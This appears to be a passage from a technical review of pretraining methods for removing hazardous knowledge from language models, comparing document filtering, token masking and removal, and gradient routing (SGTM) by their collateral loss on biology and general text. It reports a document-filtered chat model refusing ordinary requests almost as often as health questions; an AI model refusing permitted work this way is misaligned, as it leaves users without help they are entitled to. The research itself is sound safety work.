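Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, come closer to measuring a full trade-off. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and repeated this at several thresholds. For multiple-choice tests they report

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{filtered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

so 1 means no change and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The relative score is $5.8/8.7 = 0.67$, which means that the filter removed a third of the measured knowledge. They found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Across thresholds, the mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some settings and gains at others.

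When they filtered too aggressively, the model mainly lost knowledge of chemistry and biology, as one would expect for neighbouring subjects. They therefore chose among their filters by weighing the removal of hazardous knowledge against losses in these two subjects. But removing a third of the hazardous knowledge is modest, and their unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing. The result gives little indication of how much benign knowledge a stronger model would lose under thorough removal.

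Their choice of filter also shows that a classifier's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it filters real training data. A large model given written instructions for spotting hazardous text did best on a set of artificial test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when the researchers used it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Similar caution applies to the figures of 44% and 98% for O'Brien and colleagues' word list.

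### Why harmless scores can improve after filtering

Both studies gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same amount of training text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their data, while Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool. Because other text replaces each deleted document, the model trains more on the text that remains.

Suppose the budget is $D$ tokens and the filter deletes a share $q$ of the original text. The unfiltered model spends $(1-q)D$ tokens on the remaining text, and the filtered model spends all $D$. If $L_u$ and $L_f$ are the retain losses of the unfiltered and filtered models after a given amount of training, the measured change is

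$$L_f(D) - L_u(D) = \big[L_f((1-q)D) - L_u(D)\big] + \big[L_f(D) - L_f((1-q)D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of never reading the deleted text, which is usually harmful. The second is the gain from extra training on the rest. If $q$ is 8.42%, the remaining text gets about 9% more training. On the invented learning curve used earlier, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a loss of 3.00, this lowers the loss to about 2.97. A measured change of zero would mean that the harm from not reading the deleted text had cancelled out a gain of that size.

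A developer with a fixed compute budget does get this gain, which is an advantage over token masking because masking still uses computation on the hazardous tokens. But the extra training is spread over every subject, while the harmless deletions are concentrated near the forget domain. Suppose the filter deletes 40% of general biology. Even with 9% more training on the remaining text, the model trains on only about 66% as much biology as before. If the loss on a subject depended only on how much of it the model trained on, biology loss would rise from 3.00 to about 3.13. If biology made up 2% of the test text, the average retain loss would still fall.

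An experiment with proteins shows a similar pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008. In the model with 3 billion parameters, it lowered the accuracy of predicting which parts of a protein touch by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points for non-viral ones. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on non-viral sequences. This is a plausible reason for the gain, though the researchers didn't test it separately. The loss was averaged over a random sample of non-viral proteins, so it could miss worse performance on the few that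 most resemble viral ones.

### Filtering with more computation

So far, larger models seem to make document filtering more selective. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtered models improved almost exactly as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. But retroviruses accounted for most of this loss, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. Roland and colleagues also found, in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, that performance on harmless subjects held steady as size increased, while performance on the excluded subject suffered more.

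These experiments don't show what happens when useful text runs short. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied quality filters, which delete poorly written or repetitive web pages instead of hazardous ones. On a sample of 670 million tokens, their smallest model did better with most of the filters than with the full text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the full text if they trained for long enough. Adding documents with the words in random order even helped some of the larger models. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that leaving the text unfiltered becomes the best choice at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

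The fixed-budget gain depends on replacing the deleted text with other text of similar value. A developer with enough computation to train on all the available text several times could replace it only with more repetition, so the gain would shrink and each harmless document deleted by mistake would matter more. Deleting eight harmless documents for each hazardous one may therefore do little harm to a 6.9-billion-parameter model but substantial harm to a much larger one. However, Mohri and colleagues used filters that removed about half of the text or more, and they measured average loss on general web and educational text. It is still unknown how soon the same problem would affect a hazard filter that deletes less than a tenth of the text, or how much of the harm would be to knowledge of biology.

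## How does masking single tokens work, and what does it cost nearby subjects?

Document filters delete so much harmless text partly because hazardous and harmless sentences often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford measured this mixing in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. For every 1,000 pages, this filter would therefore delete 180 and leave roughly 590 that still contain some medicine. A stricter threshold would remove more of that medicine but also delete more harmless text.

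Token filtering avoids this dilemma in principle because it can mask some sentences on a page and keep others. Most of the evidence on whether this works in practice comes from Rathi and Radford's paper, published in January 2026.

### Reading a word without learning to predict it

Before anyone ignored the errors on selected tokens to remove knowledge, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did so to make training more efficient, in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*. They trained a reference model on high-quality text, compared its error on each token with that of the model they were training, and counted only the errors on tokens where the gap was largest. On mathematical web text, a model of 1.1 billion parameters that learned from 60% of the tokens scored 16.5 percentage points higher on mathematics tests than one that learned from all of them. Training can therefore ignore many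 tokens without slowing learning, but Lin and colleagues ignored the tokens that had the least to teach, whereas a safety filter ignores tokens because of their subject, however informative they are.

In normalised form, with $m_i = 0$ for flagged tokens as before, the masked loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, \ell_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}.$$

Lin and colleagues divide the loss by the number of unflagged tokens. This keeps it an average, so it doesn't shrink just because a page contains many flagged tokens.

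Token removal uses the same labels but changes the text on which each prediction depends. It replaces $\ell_i$ with

$$\tilde{\ell}_i = -\log p_\theta(w_i \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_{i-1}), \qquad \tilde{w}_j = \begin{cases} w_j & \text{if } m_j = 1 \\ h & \text{if } m_j = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the placeholder. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives useful names to the two things that change here. Each token is a target, which the model learns to predict, and also context, which the model reads when it predicts later tokens. Masking ends a token's role as a target, while removal ends both roles. In that study's experiments with corrupted text, one type of corrupted token did more damage as context than as a target, so what a model only reads can matter a good deal.

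The choice between masking and removal affects what the model learns about neighbouring subjects. Suppose a biology page contains the sentence "Naked mole-rats rarely develop tumours, because their cells stop dividing when crowded", and the classifier flags "develop tumours". Under masking, the model still sees those words when it learns to predict the explanation. Under removal, it learns only that naked mole-rats rarely do something unspecified because their cells stop dividing, so it loses the connection between cell division and tumours.

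A weakness of masking is that learning to predict later words still shapes how the model represents the flagged ones. Over many pages, a masked model can learn roughly what a tumour is without learning to write the word.

Developers also can't save effort by masking only late in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through.

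### How each token gets its label

Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics of the medical exams they planned to use as tests, and concentrated on information useful in a clinic. Their forget domain includes diagnosis, treatment and human physiology. Psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy care and non-medical genetics stay in the retain domain. Other researchers could reasonably draw this line elsewhere, which would change the measured loss of biology knowledge.

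There was no large collection of text available with every word labelled medical or non-medical, so Rathi and Radford made one using a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable subject. The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another decided whether that description was medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

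Let $a_k(i)$ be the activity of medical feature $k$ on token $i$, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The procedure labels a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features satisfy

$$a_k(i) \ge \mu_k + 4\sigma_k.$$

Requiring two features helps protect knowledge of nearby subjects, because a single broad health feature may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The procedure then also labels a token as medical if it is next to a medical token and any medical feature is active on it, however weakly. This step repeats until no labels change. In "insert the catheter", for example, "catheter" might pass the strict test, and the label could then spread to "the" and then to "insert". Without this step, the model would still learn to predict most of a medical instruction, apart from its technical terms.

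The researchers chose these cut-offs mostly by looking at the results. Running a model of 9 billion parameters over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the autoencoder's labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, with a simple linear rule that turns their internal activity into a label. They trained this rule on 8.2 million tokens from academic papers and web pages, half of them medical.

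On web pages, the final classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, against 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Part of the improvement came from first training the small language models on extra medical papers. The classifier still disagrees with the autoencoder on about 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's own labels contain mistakes. Rathi and Radford's document classifier, which uses the same pair of language models, scored 0.941 on whole pages. The two scores come from different labels, so they aren't strictly comparable, but labelling tokens appears to be harder. Any advantage of token filtering therefore has to come from removing smaller pieces of text rather than from more accurate labels.

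### Biology loss at equal medical loss

Rathi and Radford swept the filtering threshold with 521-million-parameter models. Across the tested range, from 3% to 50% of the training tokens, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss.

The mixed pages explain most of the result. To reach a high medical loss, a document filter has to delete pages that mention medicine only in passing, along with everything else on them. A token filter can remove only the mention and keep the rest of the page. But the document classifier called only 18% of pages medical, so a token filter strong enough to remove half of all tokens must also remove a lot of harmless text. In a separate set of masking runs at different thresholds, Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters made the models worse on every subject, although larger models came closer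 to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere.

There are two reasons to think the sweep makes token filtering look better than it is. The first is that token filtering can teach the model not to predict medical words. "Catheter", for example, is almost never a prediction target, so the model can learn that the word almost never comes next, however much it has learned about catheters. A document-filtered model still learns to predict the word on some of the remaining pages. Shilov and colleagues' calibration would correct for much of this effect, but Rathi and Radford plot raw losses. If the effect is large, matching the two methods on actual knowledge would require a stronger token filter, which would raise the biology loss.

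The other reason is that Rathi and Radford cleaned their biology test with the same autoencoder procedure they used to teach the classifier what to flag. If this procedure wrongly treats a cell biology term as medical, the token filter prevents the model from learning to predict it, and the test leaves it out, so the loss goes unmeasured. This benefits document filtering less, because the harmless text it deletes by mistake is mostly words that the test includes. A biology test labeled by human experts, or by a different procedure, would show how much this matters.

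Neither problem is likely to explain the whole advantage, since token filtering also does better on the exams and the relearning test, which don't share these weaknesses. But both make the size of the advantage on biology uncertain.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, setting their filters to the thresholds with the best F1 scores. For the largest models, token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

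Growth of this kind is what one would expect if filtering changes how quickly a model improves. Suppose that the medical loss of unfiltered and filtered models trained with compute $C$ is

$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}}(C) = b\,C^{-\beta}.$$

Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

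The slowdown is the same at every size if $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, but if $\beta$ is smaller, the filtered model gains less from each increase in compute and the slowdown grows. For example, if $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, 100 times more compute makes the slowdown 10 times larger. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models on medical text.

The slowdowns are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on text in proportion to its parameter count, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. This gives the following equivalent sizes for a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters.

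| Slowdown on medical text | Unfiltered model with the same medical loss |
|---|---|
| About 30 (document filtering) | About 330 million parameters |
| About 890 | 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main series |
| About 7,000 (token removal) | About 22 million parameters |

The document-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as a fairly capable small model. The figure for token removal is outside the range of the main series, so it depends on either extending the unfiltered curve downwards or using a still smaller reference model. It supports the conclusion that the token-removal model predicts medical text worse than any unfiltered model in the series, but the exact multiple is much less certain and could also be inflated by the vocabulary effect.

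The relearning test on the 1.8-billion-parameter models shows a smaller difference. Rathi and Radford used RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of forget-domain text, as the baseline. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many. Compared with document filtering, removal therefore required about nine times as many tokens and masking about twice as many.

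Relearning tokens and pretraining compute are different quantities, so a ratio of nine doesn't contradict the gap between 7,000 and 30, but it suggests that the gap in usable knowledge is smaller than the slowdowns imply. The difference between masking and removal is also consistent with the idea that a model learns something from medical words that appear in its input, even when it isn't trained to predict them.

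The abstract gives no slowdown for biology to compare with the 7,000-fold figure for medicine, which a developer who wants to keep biology would need. In Rathi and Radford's plots of medical loss against retain loss, token filtering is close to the best available trade-off across model sizes, and they report the smaller exponent only for medicine. These results make similar damage to biology unlikely, but they don't rule out a noticeable waste of compute.

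### What the models could still answer

Rathi and Radford briefly fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 questions to handle the multiple-choice format. They then tested the models on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and on parts of MMLU.

All the filtered models scored close to guessing on the two medical exams, MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU. The token-filtered models scored lower on them than the document-filtered one but about the same on the retain domain, so token filtering also did better at equal collateral loss. These exams don't depend on the model's willingness to produce medical vocabulary in running text, so they are good evidence that the result of the threshold sweep isn't merely an artefact. The researchers found a similar pattern when they skipped the extra training and scored each answer by its probability.

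The results for biology are less clear. Rathi and Radford report no noticeable harm to any of the retain subjects in their main discussion, but in the caption to the same results they write that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and did not affect other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a fall of a few points on MMLU's biology questions is within the margin of error. The drop is more believable because it appeared only in biology, whereas a general slowdown would also have lowered scores in physics and history.

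Glarou and Jaggi later found a larger loss on biology answers with token filtering than with document filtering, though their token filter also removed more medical text.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly search for online, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring the answers. Token filtering cut the correctness score by a factor of 10 according to the main text, and by up to 20 according to the figure caption. Relevance and coherence fell by a factor of 3 or 4. Document filtering had a milder effect. On ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with the medical ones removed, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The very slight decline could be chance, since there was only one training run per model.

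The printed answers show the damage better than the scores do. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes. The masked model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. It may have confused botulism with bulimia, since the retain domain included psychiatry. The model with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell division. All three filtered models gave temperature ranges for distinguishing a cold from Covid, as if "cold" referred to the weather.

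None of these questions is dangerous, so token filtering's stronger removal here means that it also loses more harmless knowledge inside the forget domain. The answers were often fluent and confident, which may be worse for a user than an admission of ignorance. A developer could train the model to decline such questions, but the model would have to be able to recognise them.

### Recognising medical questions and refusing them

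Rathi and Radford tested whether the models could recognize medical text by fitting a linear probe to each one. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, so it shows what information is easily available there. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the probe on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. A model can apparently recognize a subject even when it has little knowledge of it.

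Within medicine, however, token filtering made topics harder to tell apart. The researchers tried to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers using the internal activity of models with 61 million parameters, and the token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered model and the document-filtered one. This is probably because a model that never has to predict what follows "seizure" or "sepsis" is under little training pressure to represent the two words differently.

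This limits what a developer can do later. Rathi and Radford conclude that token filtering doesn't allow fine control over several filtered subjects at once. Suppose a developer filters out all of virology and wants the finished model to send harmless questions about vaccines to another system but refuse questions about making viruses more transmissible. If the model represents the two kinds of question in much the same way, it can't easily tell them apart, and the simplest safe policy is to refuse both. However, Rathi and Radford tested this only on their smallest models. The gap between medicine and non-medicine narrowed as models got larger, so the gap within medicine might narrow too.

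Document filtering had a drawback that showed up in refusal training but not in the exams. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary Alpaca instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. They repeated this with three random seeds. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also answered ordinary requests.

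A model can keep all of its knowledge of history or cooking and still be of little use to a user if it declines to answer questions about them. None of the measures based on loss or exam scores would detect this problem.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn after token filtering because the model only has to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. This fits the good results for token removal, but it doesn't really explain why the document-filtered model did so badly. The unfiltered model had learned to predict medical words in every kind of page, yet it refused fewer ordinary requests. When the researchers trained the models to output one special refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model also refused relatively few ordinary requests. Its excessive refusals may therefore be partly a side effect of one training recipe, and more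 varied examples could perhaps prevent them.

### Medical words and medical ability

The classifier flags tokens that are about medicine, but the developer's aim is to remove an ability, and the two don't always match. A history book may mention a cholera outbreak without teaching anyone how to treat cholera, so masking that sentence loses a little benign knowledge without helping to remove the ability. A passage on how to read a chart or plan an experiment may improve medical reasoning without containing a medical word, so the filter misses it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap and argue that their results show filtering by topic is a good approximation at scale.

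For medicine this is a fair conclusion, since the exams mostly ask for facts, and facts usually come with recognisable words. Laboratory ability may be harder to isolate, because a hazardous procedure can consist of steps that each appear in harmless protocols, with the danger coming from their order and purpose. A token classifier must then either leave the steps in place or mask them wherever they occur, which also masks ordinary laboratory biology. Rathi and Radford themselves consider this kind of filtering hard to get right for dual-use information. They propose selecting data by its measured influence on a capability instead of by its subject, but they didn't test this.

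Rathi and Radford's experiments also cover only one forget domain, medicine, and one closely related subject. Medicine has an unusually distinctive vocabulary, which helps both the autoencoder and the classifier. In computer security, where attack and defence share much of their vocabulary, a token filter might still lose less benign knowledge than a document filter, but the advantage could be much smaller. Token filtering also depends on accurate labels, since even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter considerably less effective in their tests.

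Scale could change the comparison in either direction. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer building the most capable model yet would have no stronger model to do the labelling. The researchers also warn that very large models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material supplied by a search tool. A developer could lower the threshold to catch more of the missed examples, but this would also mask more ordinary biology.

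## How does routing into removable parameters work, and what does deleting them cost?

Gradient routing uses the whole training signal, including the part that document and token filters would withhold, and then deletes the parameters reserved for hazardous knowledge. The deletion may also remove harmless knowledge that has collected in those parameters, and the rest of the network may work less well without them.

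Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024 and tested it on virology. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version that handles gradients differently and compared it with two document filters. Their experiment shows the collateral loss much more clearly, but it doesn't settle whether routing loses less than filtering.

### Routing twenty virology words

To find the gradients, the training program works backwards through the network from the loss. At each step it calculates how a value inside the network affected the error, using the values that were computed from it. Cloud and colleagues multiply each of these contributions by a mask weight. If $g(a)$ is the gradient that reaches a value $a$, and the values $b$ are computed directly from it, then

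$$g(a) = \sum_b m_{ab} \, g(b) \, \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}.$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks the gradient. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so the parameters that receive it move in the direction that makes the prediction worse. The developer can choose different weights for different tokens or documents.

In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of a set of hazardous biology papers collected by the makers of WMDP. They chose 20 tokens to route, including "virus", "influenza" and "pathogens" but also "DNA", "gene", "cell", "tumor" and "vaccine". In the first eight layers, these tokens trained only 80 dimensions of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The other 12 layers trained as usual. They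 routed the tokens regardless of context, so "cell" received the same treatment in an article about prisons as in a virology paper.

After training, they set the 80 dimensions to zero in each of the eight layers.

| Test text | Loss before ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same papers, not counting the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
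| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Ablation alone hurt performance on general text more than on hazardous biology. The 80 dimensions had been active on every text during training, so the rest of the network had come to depend on them for ordinary sentences too. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which isolates memorised passages in chosen neurons, also describes a model's general abilities adapting to neurons that the developer later removes.

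Cloud and colleagues therefore trained the ablated model on general web text for 32 steps to repair it, while blocking gradients to the deleted dimensions. This took about 4.2 million tokens, or 0.03% of the amount used in pretraining. That is far too few to reteach general knowledge, so ablation had probably disrupted how the remaining parameters worked together rather than erased much of what they held.

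The last column also includes a small relearning test. After the repair, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on two of the hazardous papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached on others. By then, about nine tenths of the original rise in loss on hazardous biology had disappeared, so the loss straight after ablation greatly overstates how much knowledge was removed. The remaining rise of 0.182 is still nearly six times the rise on general text.

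The rise of 0.032 on general text isn't negligible, however. If this model followed the invented learning curve used earlier, with an exponent of 0.1, that rise would be equivalent to losing about a tenth of the training compute, and the rise on hazardous biology to losing about half. Cloud and colleagues didn't train a filtered model of this size for comparison or test harmless biology separately. The collateral loss is probably largest in harmless biology, because the list includes words like "gene" and "vaccine".

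### Knowledge that follows the routed words

Ablation raised the loss on hazardous papers almost as much when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation, so it removed more than the ability to predict those tokens. To show how this can happen, they routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal activity in another experiment. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

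Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on routed text creates features in the reserved region. The model then uses those features on related text, so it is less likely to learn them again elsewhere. Absorption is useful when the related text is hazardous but unlabelled. But it could equally draw harmless related knowledge into the region the developer will delete. For example, a feature that helps predict "virus" in a paper on pathogens probably also helps in a paper on vaccine trials.

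A smaller experiment shows the damage to ordinary text more clearly. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of five layers and routed words more strongly the more typical they were of those stories, with "tree" routed fully, "bird" partly and "water" hardly at all. Loss on the stories they wanted to keep still rose in proportion to the amount of text they routed. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had a negligible effect, so the increase came from the routing.

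The printed stories suggest what this loss looks like. Asked to continue a story about a kind girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is presumably "tree". A model trained on filtered stories had no such gaps. When its prompt mentioned a big oak tree, it wrote a fluent story about someone called Bob who goes shopping for thread. Both models lack the concept, but routing also damaged sentences in a story that had nothing to do with trees. These are a few samples from very small models, so they don't show how common the problem is.

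Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same computation, and suggest only that routing could make this trade-off more efficient. They also found that the results were sensitive to the choice of tokens, region and mask weights, which made it hard to balance removal against retain loss.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

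Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In every block of the network, it reserves a small share of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and of the MLP hidden units. The model in their main experiment has 254 million parameters in 16 blocks, each with 32 heads and 4,096 hidden units. They reserve one head and 64 hidden units per block, which comes to about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

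The training text falls into three groups, which the program treats differently.

| Training text | In the Wikipedia experiment | Parameters used to predict | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All biology articles | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as retain domain | A random 10% of the other articles | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
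| Unlabelled | The other 90% | All | All |

When training on a biology article, the program calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the shared parameters to zero before the update. The shared parameters include the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, so only articles outside biology update the embedding of a word like "enzyme".

When an article is labelled as retain domain, the program sets the reserved parameters to zero before the model makes its prediction. Shilov and colleagues use this step in place of the repair that Cloud and colleagues did afterwards, and they only calibrate the finished model.

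Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. In practice, this group is meant for text that the classifier is unsure about, but here it consists of ordinary non-biology articles, some of which contain a little biology. Because the reserved parameters stay active on these articles, they may learn some of that biology, which matters most when labels are incomplete. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters.

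### A network with three weights

Cloud and colleagues block gradients at activations, the values that pass from one part of the network to the next. Shilov and colleagues let gradients pass and discard them only at the parameters. A network with one reserved weight, $f$, and two shared weights, $r$ and $v$, shows why this matters:

$$h = f x, \qquad u = r h, \qquad y = h + v u, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2.$$

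The value $h$ reaches the output $y$ both directly and through $u$. Suppose that $x = 1$, $f = 1$, $r = 2$, $v = -1$ and the target $t$ is $-2$. The output is then $-1$ and the loss is 0.5. The correct gradient for the reserved weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = (y - t)(1 + v r)\,x = 1 - 2 = -1,$$

where the direct path contributes $1$ and the path through $u$ contributes $-2$.

| Training on forget-domain text | Gradient for $f$ (reserved) | Gradient for $r$ (shared) | Gradient for $v$ (shared) |
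|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Masking parameter gradients | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking the activation gradient at $u$ | +1 | 0 | 2 |

With parameter masking, the reserved weight still gets the correct gradient. A step of size 0.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers the loss to 0.405. Masking at $u$ cuts off one of the two paths, so $f$ receives only the direct contribution and falls to 0.9, which by itself would raise the loss to 0.605.

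The mask at $u$ also fails to protect $v$, because the gradient reaches $v$ before $u$. This shared weight learns from the forget-domain text and stays in the model after ablation. In a real network, $v$ corresponds to the second matrix of an MLP, which carries the hidden units' values back to the rest of the model. The numbers in this example were chosen to make the effect obvious, and masking activations will not usually reverse a gradient as it does here. But it does distort the gradients of parameters below the mask, while parameters above it still learn from the text.

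### What the Wikipedia models lost

For their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles make up 3.7%. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deletes the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deletes articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained three models for each method, averaged the losses, and converted the averages into compute penalties, where a higher penalty means a higher loss relative to the unfiltered model.

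| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on neighbouring knowledge | Penalty on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The penalties can also be expressed as model sizes, since compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On neighbouring knowledge, the SGTM model performs like an unfiltered model of about 200 million parameters, compared with 245 million for the weak filter and 146 million for the strict filter. On biology, SGTM performs like a model of about 25 million parameters and the weak filter like one of 57 million. SGTM's biology figure lies outside the range of the reference models.

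The paper gives SGTM's general penalty as 5% in its results and 6% in its introduction, and the appendix that calculates it uses both. Rounding or an earlier set of runs could explain the difference, which is too small to matter. The appendix also attributes the penalty to the computation that masking requires, which is more confusing because the penalty is calculated from the final loss and doesn't depend on how long masking takes.

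Two simple effects could account for most of the penalty. Ablation makes the model 1.7% smaller, and its shared parameters received no updates from the 3.7% of the text that was about biology. If the model could learn as much about history and culture from biology articles as from other articles, these effects together would waste about 5% of the compute. It can probably learn less from them, in which case some of the penalty comes from interference between the two groups of parameters.

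The gap between SGTM and filtering is larger than 5%, because the filtered models gained from extra training on general articles. Measured in training compute, the SGTM model is about 14% behind the weak filter's model on general knowledge and 17% behind the strict filter's. These figures are rough. Deleting 3.7% of the text leaves room for only about 4% more training on the rest, yet the weak filter's model gained 10%. Either a model with no biology to learn has more capacity for other subjects, or the compute penalties are off by a few percentage points.

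### Why neighbouring knowledge suffers most

The neighbouring penalty of 38% is far too large to come only from a slightly smaller model and a few missing updates. The model trained with the weak filter never read the biology articles, and its penalty is only 7%. SGTM's penalty is much larger, even though its training included all the medicine, chemistry and environment articles.

Absorption is the most likely reason. Nine tenths of the neighbouring articles are unlabelled, so the reserved parameters are active when the model trains on them. If an article on antibiotics contains a passage on bacterial cell walls, the model can use biology features in the reserved parameters to predict it, and ablation then deletes those features. Worse prediction of that passage is intended, but the loss measured over the whole article doesn't separate it from collateral damage to the rest.

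Wybitul and colleagues found signs of this effect inside the models. They trained six models on Wikipedia with the same recipe, applying SGTM for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, and measured how far apart the models' internal representations of different subjects were. More SGTM moved biology away from both general and neighbouring subjects, but only about two thirds as much from the neighbouring ones. Neighbouring and general subjects also drifted slightly apart, although the recipe treats them identically. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology in the neighbouring articles caused this.

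They didn't delete the reserved parameters, so these distances don't directly measure how much knowledge would be lost by doing so. But separation did help when they removed biology with a form of gradient ascent instead. At the same rise in biology loss, the well-separated models lost about a quarter as much neighbouring knowledge as the ordinary model. Routing therefore seems to separate biology from neighbouring knowledge enough to be useful, but not enough to delete one without damaging the other.

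### Is the trade-off better than filtering?

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter because it has a higher biology loss at any given retain loss, which is true of the lines they plot. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics as the forget domain and history, biography and transport as the neighbours.

But at equal general loss, the filtered models haven't finished training. Once they finish, the two models have better general knowledge but also slightly more knowledge of biology, so neither method is better on both measures.

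The finished models do support a narrower conclusion, that SGTM preserves more neighbouring knowledge than the strict filter does. Its loss is lower on neighbouring subjects and higher on biology, so it does better on both without any need to match checkpoints. A developer who would otherwise delete every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment to keep biology out would preserve more of those subjects with SGTM, though the model would lose some general knowledge. This is probably the best evidence for SGTM when labels are reasonably good.

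However, the strict filter is a crude baseline, because it deletes an article on plate tectonics as readily as one on infectious disease. Shilov and colleagues did not test a filter that deletes only the neighbouring articles with a lot of biology, or token masking, which could remove only the biology passages. Either might do much better than the strict filter.

SGTM has a higher biology penalty than the weak filter (99% versus 95%), but it also has a higher penalty on neighbouring knowledge (38% versus 7%). Matching the weak filter's removal of biology knowledge would require a weaker version of SGTM.

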